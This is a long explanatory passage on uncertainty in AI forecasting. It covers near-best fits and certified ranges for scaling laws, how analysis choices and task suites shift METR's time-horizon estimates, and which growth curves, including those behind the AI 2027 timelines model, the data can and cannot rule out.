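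A similar search gives a *certified prediction range*, which is guaranteed to contain the forecast of every fit in the Rashomon set. To find the upper end, the program always examines the box with the highest possible forecast next. It discards boxes in which every fit is too poor and splits those that might contain a good enough fit. The search ends when every fit in the top box is within a slightly looser tolerance, and the highest forecast in that box becomes the upper end of the range. The program finds the lower end the same way, using the lowest forecasts instead. Each end is the forecast of a fit that is at least almost good enough, so the range isn't needlessly wide.

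In ten simulated runs with 2% noise, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits whose fitting losses were both within 1% of the minimum and differed by less than 0.12%. At 300 times the largest run, the two fits differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach the same loss. The certified range for the loss at that point was 0.120 to 0.239. A better search program could not remove this ambiguity, because both fits were already almost as good as possible. But Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the data so that several scaling laws would fit well, so the 74.6-fold difference is a possible result rather than a typical one.

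Each end of the range took at most 45 seconds to calculate for a formula with three values to estimate, but the worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the number of values. For the standard formula, which has five, Mlodozeniec and Frei could certify how close a fit was to the best, but certifying prediction ranges at the small tolerances they needed took too much computation. The 14-fold and 146-fold differences therefore come from an ordinary search. Nobody has yet calculated a certified range for those four data sets at a tolerance such as 1%.

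The guarantee also covers only the values in the starting box. A narrow box could exclude good fits and make the forecast look more certain than it is. Mlodozeniec and Frei reduced this risk by making their boxes wide enough to contain all the usual starting values.

### How much worse may a fit be?

The range depends heavily on the tolerance. In the toy data, a tolerance of 1% of the best fitting loss allows exponents from about 0.14 to 0.16, and the compute needed for a loss of 2.2 varies less than twofold. With the same formula and measurements, a tolerance of 40% allows exponents from 0.10 to 0.20 and gives the 90-fold difference in the table.

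When the noise level of the measurements is known, there is a principled way to set the tolerance. *Confidence intervals by constrained optimization* describes intervals based on *profile likelihood*. The analyst fixes one parameter at a trial value, refits the others, and keeps the value if the fit worsens by no more than a threshold from the chi-squared distribution. For a 95% interval with normally distributed errors, the sum of squared errors may rise by 3.84 times the noise variance. If the toy measurements have a standard deviation of 0.02, the allowed rise is 3.84 × 0.0004 = 0.0015, slightly more than the fitting loss of the best fit. The interval for the exponent then runs from about 0.06 to 0.24, and it includes some fits in which the loss never falls to 2.2.

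This interval is also a set of near-best fits, but its tolerance is chosen so that, if an analyst repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true exponent, provided the formula and the noise estimate were right. A 1% Rashomon set doesn't have this property, and in the toy case it is far too narrow to be a 95% interval.

With more runs, the statistical tolerance becomes a smaller share of the total error. If the best fit's squared errors add up to about n times the noise variance for n runs, the tolerance is roughly 3.84/n of that total, or 38% for ten runs and 4.7% for the 81 Delphi runs. Mlodozeniec and Frei used a different error measure, so these percentages are only a rough guide. By that guide, a 1% tolerance looks strict for ten simulated runs, and a fit 180% above the minimum looks clearly worse than the best one in any of the four real data sets.

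Tolerances based on sample size also exist for other kinds of model. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) compares classifiers by their error rates and increases the tolerance until the confidence intervals for two error rates stop overlapping. More data narrows the intervals and so reduces the tolerance. The method can still group models whose error rates differ by a small but statistically significant amount.

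### Why bootstrap intervals answer another question

Most researchers who report uncertainty in a scaling law use a bootstrap. Besiroglu and colleagues resampled their 240 Chinchilla runs 4,000 times and refitted the formula each time. The spread of these fits estimates how much the best fit would change with a new sample of runs. For budgets of at least 10²⁶ operations, their fits were consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

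Barkeshli and colleagues used a version of the bootstrap that keeps every run but randomly flips the signs of the errors. In the toy data, the best fit is about 0.02 below the measurement at 16 units of compute. Flipping that error puts the measurement about 0.02 below the original fit and moves the best exponent from 0.15 to about 0.20. A bootstrap would therefore reveal much of the ambiguity in this case, even though it keeps only one fit per resample.

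The bootstrap can fail if the optimizer doesn't find the best fit to each new data set. Barkeshli and colleagues started every refit from the original solution, which saves time but may cause the search to miss a better solution farther away. The Chinchilla team's optimizer stopped too early, which made their original fit inaccurate and affected their bootstrap even more, because the refitted values hardly moved from their starting points.

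A Rashomon set is calculated from one set of measurements and doesn't account for how other runs might have differed. Mlodozeniec and Frei note that each measured loss comes from a single training run, and that a new random seed could change both the best fit and the set around it. *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) addresses this for lists of candidate models. It defines the true Rashomon set as the models whose expected error, rather than their error on one sample, is close enough to the best. At a chosen confidence level, its method gives an inner set containing only true members and an outer set containing all of them.

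Bayesian methods give each possible curve a probability. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) trains a neural network on curves simulated from a prior, so that the network can turn a few measurements into a distribution of forecasts. Its uncertainty estimates were better than those of several other Bayesian methods on many real scaling laws. When the measurements barely constrain the floor, though, the forecast depends largely on which floors are likely under the prior.

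### When the formula is wrong

None of the intervals for a single formula account for the possibility that the formula is wrong. The simulated runs in Mlodozeniec and Frei's example came from a power law that becomes less steep partway through and has no floor, but their fits can represent the flattening only by adding a floor. At 300 times the largest run, the true loss is about 0.045, well below the certified range of 0.120 to 0.239. The certificate is still correct, because the range contains the forecast of every near-best fit of the chosen formula.

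An analyst who had repeated a few runs to measure the noise would have had good reason to doubt the formula before making the forecast. The noise has a standard deviation of only 2%, but the minimum fitting loss implies that even the best fit misses the ten runs by about 6% on average.

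## How much does a measured AI time horizon depend on analysis choices?

Many forecasts of AI capabilities start from the *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025 and plots it against the systems' release dates.

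### From task times to a horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. A timed task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. They then ran each AI on each task about eight times and counted each attempt as a success or a failure.

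For each AI, they fitted a logistic curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the logarithm of the task length, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The fit estimates two numbers. One is h, the 50% time horizon, which is the value of t at which p is one half. The other is the slope β, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. An AI with a horizon of one hour and a slope of 1 has an 80% chance of success on 15-minute tasks and a 20% chance on four-hour tasks.

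The same curve gives the 80% horizon, h·(1/4)^(1/β), which was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon in the 2025 data. The two horizons aren't independent measurements. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa points out that improving at long tasks can lower an AI's 80% horizon, because a curve with only two parameters can't fit success rates on short and long tasks separately.

A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length may still consistently succeed or fail on individual tasks of that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third.

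The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates. The line gives a doubling time of 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240) for models from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of two seconds, to o3 in 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes.

### What the 2025 paper varied

Kwa and colleagues used the trend to forecast when an AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours). They then changed the inputs to see how far the date moved, which amounts to a small multiverse analysis. They resampled the tasks, the AIs and the AIs' attempts, and tried ten combinations of settings for weighting the tasks and for regularisation, a penalty that discourages steep curves. They also multiplied each task's length by a random factor to simulate errors in the human times. Each test used 10,000 random variations.

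The central forecast was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Using only the seven leading AIs from 2024 and 2025 would have put half the probability in 2027 or earlier.

Throughout, the analysis modeled success as a logistic function of log task length and horizon growth as exponential over time. Kwa and colleagues warned that the interval left out future changes in the trend and differences between their tasks and real work. They considered these two omissions the larger part of their uncertainty.

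The forecast looks so stable partly because an error shared by all the horizons matters little on an exponential trend. If every measured horizon were twice its true value, the forecast would be off by one doubling, or about seven months. An error in the doubling time changes the forecast more. Going from 110 minutes to 167 hours takes 6.5 doublings. That is 3.7 years if each doubling takes 207 days, but 2.3 years if each takes 131 days.

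### The penalty on steep curves

In March 2026, METR published a note on how analysis choices affect individual horizons, after finding that its regularisation penalty had made every AI's curve slightly too flat. Correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 20%.

A flatter curve lengthens some horizons and shortens others. If an AI succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks, its curve reaches 50% at nine hours with a slope of 1 and at 11.5 hours with a slope of 0.9. For a weak AI that succeeds on only 10% of one-hour tasks, the same flattening shortens the horizon from 6.7 minutes to 5.2.

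The strength of this penalty was one of the settings Kwa and colleagues varied in 2025, and it hardly affected the trend. But none of their ten combinations removed the penalty entirely, and no AI in 2025 was as close to the end of the task suite as the leading ones were a year later. An analysis choice that has little effect on the doubling time can still affect the newest AI's measured horizon.

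### Eleven other curves

The note's main test case is Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that had the longest measured horizon in March 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. METR changed the model's results to show a success on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

This happens because the fit gives heavy weight to unlikely results. The loss for each attempt is minus the logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to the actual outcome, and a logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. A failure where the curve predicted 99.9% success adds 6.9 to the loss, as much as ten failures where it predicted 50%. A few careless errors on easy tasks therefore flatten the whole curve, which pushes the 50% point towards longer task lengths, where there are few tasks to constrain it.

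METR tried eleven alternatives that might handle such errors better. Some kept the logistic shape but gave all AIs the same slope or capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%. Others used curves with thicker tails, minimised squared errors, or let the data determine the shape, as splines and rolling averages do. Reasonable choices moved Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon.

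METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting each AI's results on it. The logistic curve with a common slope had the lowest error on both measures METR used. Estimating a separate slope for each AI apparently adds more noise than information.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, confirmed this result with 26 AIs, then found a curve that did better. METR had tried a common slope and a separate spline for each AI, but had not combined the two ideas by fitting one spline shared by all the AIs. Nguyen and Fithian's two shared-spline models beat the common-slope logistic on all 12 of their measures of held-out prediction, though some of the margins were small compared with the uncertainty.

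The spline is nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, so AIs find all of these tasks about equally hard. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For several AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the spline estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the spline and the logistic nearly coincide.

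### Sixteen estimates for one AI

METR's note also covers two other analysis choices. The first is whether to include the 34 public tasks, out of 228 in total, since an AI might have seen them in training. Dropping them changes the 50% horizon by 5 to 10% for most AIs, but Opus 4.6's falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it did very well on a handful of public eight-hour research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine.

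The second choice is how to treat errors in the task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of expert guesses are within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that appear longest are likely to be overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest AIs. To correct for this, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction is very uncertain because adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

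METR reports corrected figures for several curves, with and without the public tasks. The table gives Opus 4.6's 50% horizon in hours. Most of the uncorrected figures are back-calculated from METR's percentage changes, so they are approximate.

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, noise corrected | Private tasks | Private tasks, noise corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
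| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, common slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weibull (a survival curve) | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

The published figure is the highest of the sixteen estimates and 2.3 times the lowest. The analysis choices also interact. Correcting for noise lowers the standard estimate by 36% but the common-slope estimate by only 6%, so the choice of curve matters much less after the correction.

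### Do the tasks matter more than the analysis?

METR concludes that the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choices in the analysis, and the table gives this some support. When the set of tasks is fixed, the remaining estimates differ by a factor of at most 1.8, compared with up to 2.1 when the noise correction is fixed and up to 2.2 when the curve is fixed.

The uncertainty from sampling tasks is even larger. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which METR calculates by resampling task families, tasks and attempts. The upper bound is 5.5 times the 12-hour estimate, while the estimate is only 2.3 times the lower bound. The three forks in the table can therefore lower the estimate about as much as task sampling can. The upper bound also depends partly on the analysis, because the suite has no tasks longer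 than 30 hours and any longer horizon is extrapolated from the fitted curve.

Resampling can't account for kinds of task that METR never included. According to Kwa's note, horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. The horizon also depends on whose time is used to measure the tasks. On a small set of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AIs' results matched the contractors' times better. A horizon in maintainers' time would be far shorter. These differences are much larger than any in the table, but they are differences of estimand, meaning what the horizon is supposed to measure.

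Some choices about the human times would raise the horizons. METR ignores failed human attempts, partly because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Using an arithmetic mean of the human times would add about 25% to the average. An analyst could therefore defend a higher figure than the published one, which is the highest in the table.

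METR's claim holds up better for the doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the human times that ErnestScribbler tried, even though a systematic timing error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Changing the tasks had a larger effect.

### A new suite and a faster trend

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, re-estimated the time horizons of 14 AIs. It added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and revised 53. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, which made little difference on the new tasks.

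| AIs in the trend | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Two years' growth, old suite | Two years' growth, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 13-fold | 13-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 21-fold | 48-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 104-fold | 302-fold |

(The growth figures follow from the doubling times. METR did not retest the three earliest AIs, so the trend since 2019 uses their old estimates in both columns.)

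The trend since 2023 is steeper on the new task suite because the older AIs' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose. One version of GPT-4 went from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just outside its original 95% interval, and GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214, well inside its original interval. Between these two AIs, the horizon doubled four times on the old suite and almost six times on the new one. The two trends also use slightly different sets of AIs, so the tasks may not explain the whole change. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and accepts that this changes what it is estimating.

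The choice of starting year matters more than the choice of suite, and it bears on whether growth is exponential at all. The recent trend also depends on the longest tasks. The new suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Random errors in those 26 estimates would largely cancel out. If the estimates were all twice the true length, however, the newest horizons could be up to double their true values while GPT-4's stayed the same, adding up to one false doubling to the trend. ErnestScribbler raises a related problem that nobody has been able to test with the public data. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the lengths of those tasks would be too short compared with the easy ones.

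### The ceiling of the suite

Horizons soon reached lengths that the new suite could barely measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If an AI succeeds on nearly every task, the results contain very little information about where its success rate would fall to 50%, and more attempts at the same tasks would not help much.

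METR published a new assessment on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that leading AIs such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 110 days.

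A working week is longer than any task in the previous suite, so that estimate depends on the tasks METR has added. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some of these as much longer and others as more open-ended. In one of the open-ended tasks, AIs designed new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Longer tasks could also change what a doubling of the time horizon means. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the time a task takes humans should track its difficulty for AIs as closely above 30 hours as it does below, and the curve may have another flat stretch there like the one between two and 30 minutes.

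## Which growth curves for AI capability have been ruled out?

To turn measured time horizons into a forecast, an analyst has to choose a curve. METR uses an exponential, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A *superexponential* curve bends upwards from that line because each doubling takes less time than the one before. An S-curve flattens as it nears its ceiling. All three have defenders who rely on METR's data.

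### Three curves in an appendix

The first version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) fitted three curves to the horizons of 11 leading AIs: an exponential, a straight line in raw time, and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity on a definite date. It reports in Appendix D.1 that the exponential explains at least 96% of the variation and that the other two fit poorly.

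The straight line is easy to reject. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in February 2019, and GPT-5 had one of 137 minutes in August 2025. If the horizon had grown by the same number of minutes every year, it would have reached 100 minutes by November 2023, but the version of GPT-4 released that month had a horizon of 8.6 minutes.

The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because the 11 horizons span more than ten doublings, from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Over that range, a curve that is typically off by a third of a doubling can still explain 99% of the variation.

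Kwa and colleagues also considered a double exponential, an S-curve, and models of random growth that eventually reach infinity. They set these aside because extra parameters would probably overfit 11 data points. The risk of overfitting is a good reason not to forecast with such curves, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong. As with the toy data, an S-curve with a very high ceiling and a double exponential whose growth rate rises very slowly are both practically exponentials. Data that fit an exponential can therefore rule out only some members of each family, such as S-curves with low ceilings.

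According to the appendix's own discussion of S-curves, predicting when or whether the horizon will plateau is "essentially impossible" without any sign of levelling off. Kwa and colleagues keep this wording in the paper's later version, which covers 12 AIs. METR now goes further on its web page, calling a logistic S-curve "a poor fit" because growth has not slowed. But an S-curve with a high enough ceiling would fit about as well as an exponential. A better reason for not using one, which METR also gives, is that small differences in early data can lead to very different ceilings.

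The paper also includes an argument for a curve that reaches infinity. If an AI could do every task human experts can do, however long, at a given success rate, its horizon at that rate would be infinite. For the horizon to become infinite on a particular date, it would at some point have to grow faster than exponentially. A hyperbola could therefore describe future growth correctly even if it fits past data badly.

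### Minutes or logarithms?

In August 2025, a blogger tried the hyperbola again, fitting H = A/(t₁ − t)^q, where t₁ is the date the horizon H becomes infinite and a smaller q makes the final rise more abrupt. With q between 1 and 3, t₁ fell between late 2025 and November 2026. With q = 2, the total squared error was 0.21, compared with 1.29 for an exponential.

Another blogger found that the comparison was unfair. The first blogger had fitted the hyperbola to raw time and the exponential to logarithms, then scored both in raw time. When the second blogger refitted the exponential to raw time, its error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also had the smaller error when both curves were fitted to logarithms. The first blogger agreed and corrected the post.

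The first blogger had also noticed that the fit kept improving as q rose to 40. A hyperbola with a large q and a distant t₁ is almost an exponential, so this was another sign that the data did not favour a sharp rise.

A similar problem affects the best-known case for an S-curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to data on 15 leading AIs, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's turning point, where growth starts to slow, is 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. An error of 340 means a typical miss of about 18, which must be in minutes because no AI in the data had a horizon near 18 hours.

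METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the time horizons, but Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the raw minutes and scored both curves on the raw minutes too. A comparison with only five AIs shows how much this matters. The horizons for GPT-4 and o1 come from the first version of METR's paper, and GPT-2's comes from an online review of the later version. Those for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's figures from August 2025, as given by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. (The 110 minutes for o3 in the previous section is a different METR estimate.) The exponential is the best fit to the logarithms, and the S-curve, which has a ceiling of 185 minutes, is close to the best fit to the minutes.

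| AI | Measured horizon | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 2 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 0.000005 seconds |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 minutes | 12 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 39 minutes | 47 minutes | 41 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 92 minutes | 75 minutes | 93 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 minutes | 110 minutes | 138 minutes |
| Total squared error, minutes | | 1,090 | 59 |
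| Total squared error, logarithms | | 0.25 | 172 |

The S-curve's error is about 18 times smaller when measured in minutes but nearly 700 times larger when measured in logarithms. Its prediction for GPT-2's horizon is about 400,000 times too short, which adds almost nothing to the total in minutes because the miss is only 0.03 minutes. If a curve were wrong by a factor of two for both GPT-2 and GPT-5, the GPT-5 miss would add about 17 million times as much squared error as the GPT-2 miss in minutes, and the same amount in logarithms.

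Refitting the exponential in the table to minutes lowers its error from 1,090 to about 125 and shortens its doubling time to about five months. The S-curve still has less than half that error, but it has an extra parameter and there are only five data points.

Ge and colleagues' other results show the same effect. They also fitted a model in which an AI's horizon is the product of two parts, the ability of the base model and an improvement from training it to reason. One version used an exponential for each part. This version becomes a plain exponential if the reasoning part is close to zero, so it should be able to fit at least about as well as METR's exponential. Yet its mean squared error was 2,875, more than eight times as large. This can happen because Ge and colleagues fitted the product model to the AIs' individual successes and failures, not to the horizons. They acknowledge that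 the comparison "is not fair".

Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty in a horizon is roughly proportional to its length. A ten-minute error is trivial for GPT-5 but enormous for GPT-2. An analyst who cares most about the newest AIs could drop the oldest ones and fit every curve to the rest in the same way.

The data also showed no slowdown by the summer of 2025. By its turning point, an S-curve's percentage growth rate has fallen to half its initial rate. But from o1 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled about every 136 days, faster than METR's long-run figure of 207 days. An S-curve can match this and still reach its turning point in mid-2025 only if its early growth was even faster. The S-curve in the table starts with a doubling time of 72 days, which is why its value for GPT-2 is so low.

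### What newer AIs did to the S-curve

An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its turning point. METR's time horizons were 92 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. A curve that fits both and has its turning point in early June must have a ceiling of about 200 minutes.

An AI had already exceeded that ceiling when Ge and colleagues published their paper in February 2026. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, with a horizon of about five hours, according to Cotra. Later in February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Even the lower end of the 95% interval for that estimate, 5.3 hours, is well above the ceiling.

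Ge and colleagues also suggest that growth may have become linear. Between o1 and GPT-5, the horizon rose by about 12 minutes a month. At that rate, it would have reached about three and a half hours by February 2026, which is also too low.

Their product model multiplies two S-curves, one for base ability with a turning point in November 2024 and one for reasoning with a turning point in June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several such curves grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each part levels off, and finally stops growing. On this account, the steady trend came from one technology taking over as another leveled off, and continuing it would require another breakthrough. The forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens.

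No such plateau had appeared by November 2026. According to Newsroom America, METR's updated chart shows some capabilities still improving exponentially. The idea behind the product model could still be right, since a new breakthrough might have arrived or the reasoning curve might reach its turning point later than estimated.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* opens its list of premature slowdown forecasts with the original S-curve forecast. Official solar power forecasts, for example, repeatedly showed new installations levelling off, but installations kept growing. The essay accepts that every exponential eventually ends, but argues that the end needn't come just when someone analyses the data.

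For a trend that nobody understands, the essay recommends Lindy's law, under which the trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is t/(T + t). If the AI trend is dated from 2019, T = 7 and the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. But if the trend changed when reasoning models appeared in late 2024, T was only about two years by late 2026, and the chance rises to 50%.

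Ge and colleagues describe the plateau as a plausible alternative and do not claim to have refuted METR. That modest claim is sound and agrees with METR's own appendix. In the later conference version, *Position*, they change the title from a question to a statement, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", and call for more rigorous ways of evaluating forecasts.

### Four shapes that fit equally well

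A February 2026 reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, avoids the problem of mismatched fits by comparing several curves within one statistical model. It gives each AI an ability and each task a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the human time, plus a random amount, because tasks of the same length aren't equally hard. Ability then follows one of four curves over time:

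- a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon
- a quadratic, which means accelerating growth
- a power law, which can be faster or slower than exponential
- an S-curve with a ceiling on ability

All four models use the same data, likelihood and treatment of tasks. The main score, ELPD-LOO, estimates how well a model predicts results left out of the fit. The four scores differ by at most about six points, and the models' predicted success rates are almost equally accurate. But ELPD-LOO mostly tests predictions for AIs from the period already measured, where the four curves nearly coincide.

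The forecasts differ much more:

| Curve for ability | One-month horizon, mean date (95% interval) | 125-year horizon, mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
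| S-curve | Almost never reached | Almost never reached |

The three curves without a ceiling predict dates within ten months of each other for when an AI will have a one-month horizon, and their intervals overlap. For a 125-year horizon, the dates differ by up to two years and seven months. Going from one month to 125 years takes 10.6 doublings. On the straight line, these take about 4.3 months each, or about 3.8 years in total, while on the quadratic they take just over two years. The S-curve's predictions differ from those of all three, although it fits the data about equally well.

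This S-curve also differs from the one Ge and colleagues tested. Theirs caps the horizon in minutes, so growth has to start at a constant percentage rate and then slow down. The reanalysis caps ability, which corresponds roughly to the logarithm of the horizon, so the percentage growth rate can rise before it falls. Evidence against one doesn't necessarily count against the other.

The reanalysis does narrow the choice in one respect. The power law allowed for slower growth than an exponential, but the data did not support this. In a further model, ability becomes infinite on some date, but the data hardly moved the estimate of that date from what the prior had assumed.

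The intervals in the table are too narrow because the reanalysis treats the human task times as exactly known. The main version also leaves out METR's older measurements. Thomas Kwa commented that the data go back to 2019 and that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit the whole period best. When the author added the older data, the scores differed by only about three points, but the data now had a visible bend that no single smooth curve followed well.

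### Eight curves tested on later data

A curve's accuracy on AIs released after the period it was fitted to is a better test for forecasting. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used this test to compare eight curves on four measures of capability: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, Epoch's general index of benchmark scores, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks.

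In the formulas, y is the measure and t is time:

| Curve | Formula | Can growth slow down? |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | No |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Yes |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one bend | Yes |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t), c ≥ 0 | No |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct², c ≥ 0 | No |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | No |
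| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct), c > 0 | No |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | No |

(For METR's data, y is already a logarithm, so the straight line is METR's exponential and the "exponential" is a double exponential.)

Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, because a burst of releases can look like faster progress. One version included only AIs that set a new record, and another included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the record on each day, one as a series of steps and the other with straight lines between records.

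Epoch AI fitted every curve to a short early period of data, measured the errors on later data, then added one observation and repeated the process. It had chosen in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. For two of the four data treatments, it averaged the errors in two ways. In all, it made 24 comparisons of the eight curves. It also checked whether dropping a single observation, or a tenth of the daily data, would change which curve did best.

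Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, including the time horizon. The best curve for those three was the reasoning split, in which reasoning models jump ahead and then improve two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. A single straight line was best on the fourth measure, WeirdML, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

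This study is more demanding than the earlier comparisons because it puts all the curves through the same test on later data. But the winning curve has an advantage that is hard to remove, because it gives reasoning models their own line. Nobody would have thought of doing that before such models existed, so the choice of curve may have depended on the data later used to test it.

None of the eight curves has a ceiling, and six can't slow down. This largely suits Epoch AI's question of whether progress had recently become faster than a constant trend. The relevant rivals for that question have constant or rising growth, so a curve that levels off in 2030 would add little. The omission matters only if someone uses the result to argue that no plateau is coming, which the study didn't test. Similarly, the toy study compared only a straight line and an exponential, so it didn't test an S-curve.

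### The dispute over AI 2027

The choice of curve strongly affected *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its timelines model forecasts when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extends METR's 80% time horizon until it reaches the length the forecasters think a superhuman coder needs. They gave 45% of the weight to a superexponential curve, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last.

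If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

T + Td + Td² + … + Td^(n−1) = T(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d).

As n grows, this approaches T/(1 − d). With T = 4.5 months and d = 0.9, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months.

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model. One objection was that the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on T and d, not on how capable AI is now. An AI with a present horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one with a present horizon of 15 minutes. titotal also ran the model backwards and found that the superexponential version fit past horizons poorly.

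The forecasters' full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025), argues that doubling time depends on how capable AIs already are, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. Suppose doublings take five months at a horizon of 15 minutes. With d = 0.9, a doubling would have taken about 40 months at a horizon of one millisecond. This answers the objection only if doubling time does depend on the horizon, which the two sides disagree about.

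The forecasters agreed that the poor match with the past was largely due to a bug. Fixing it delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. This fix and other corrections, some prompted by another critic, moved the median for one forecaster's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. After the fix, the superexponential version matched the past much better and the exponential version matched it worse. The forecasters say this was luck, because they hadn't tested the model on the past before publishing it.

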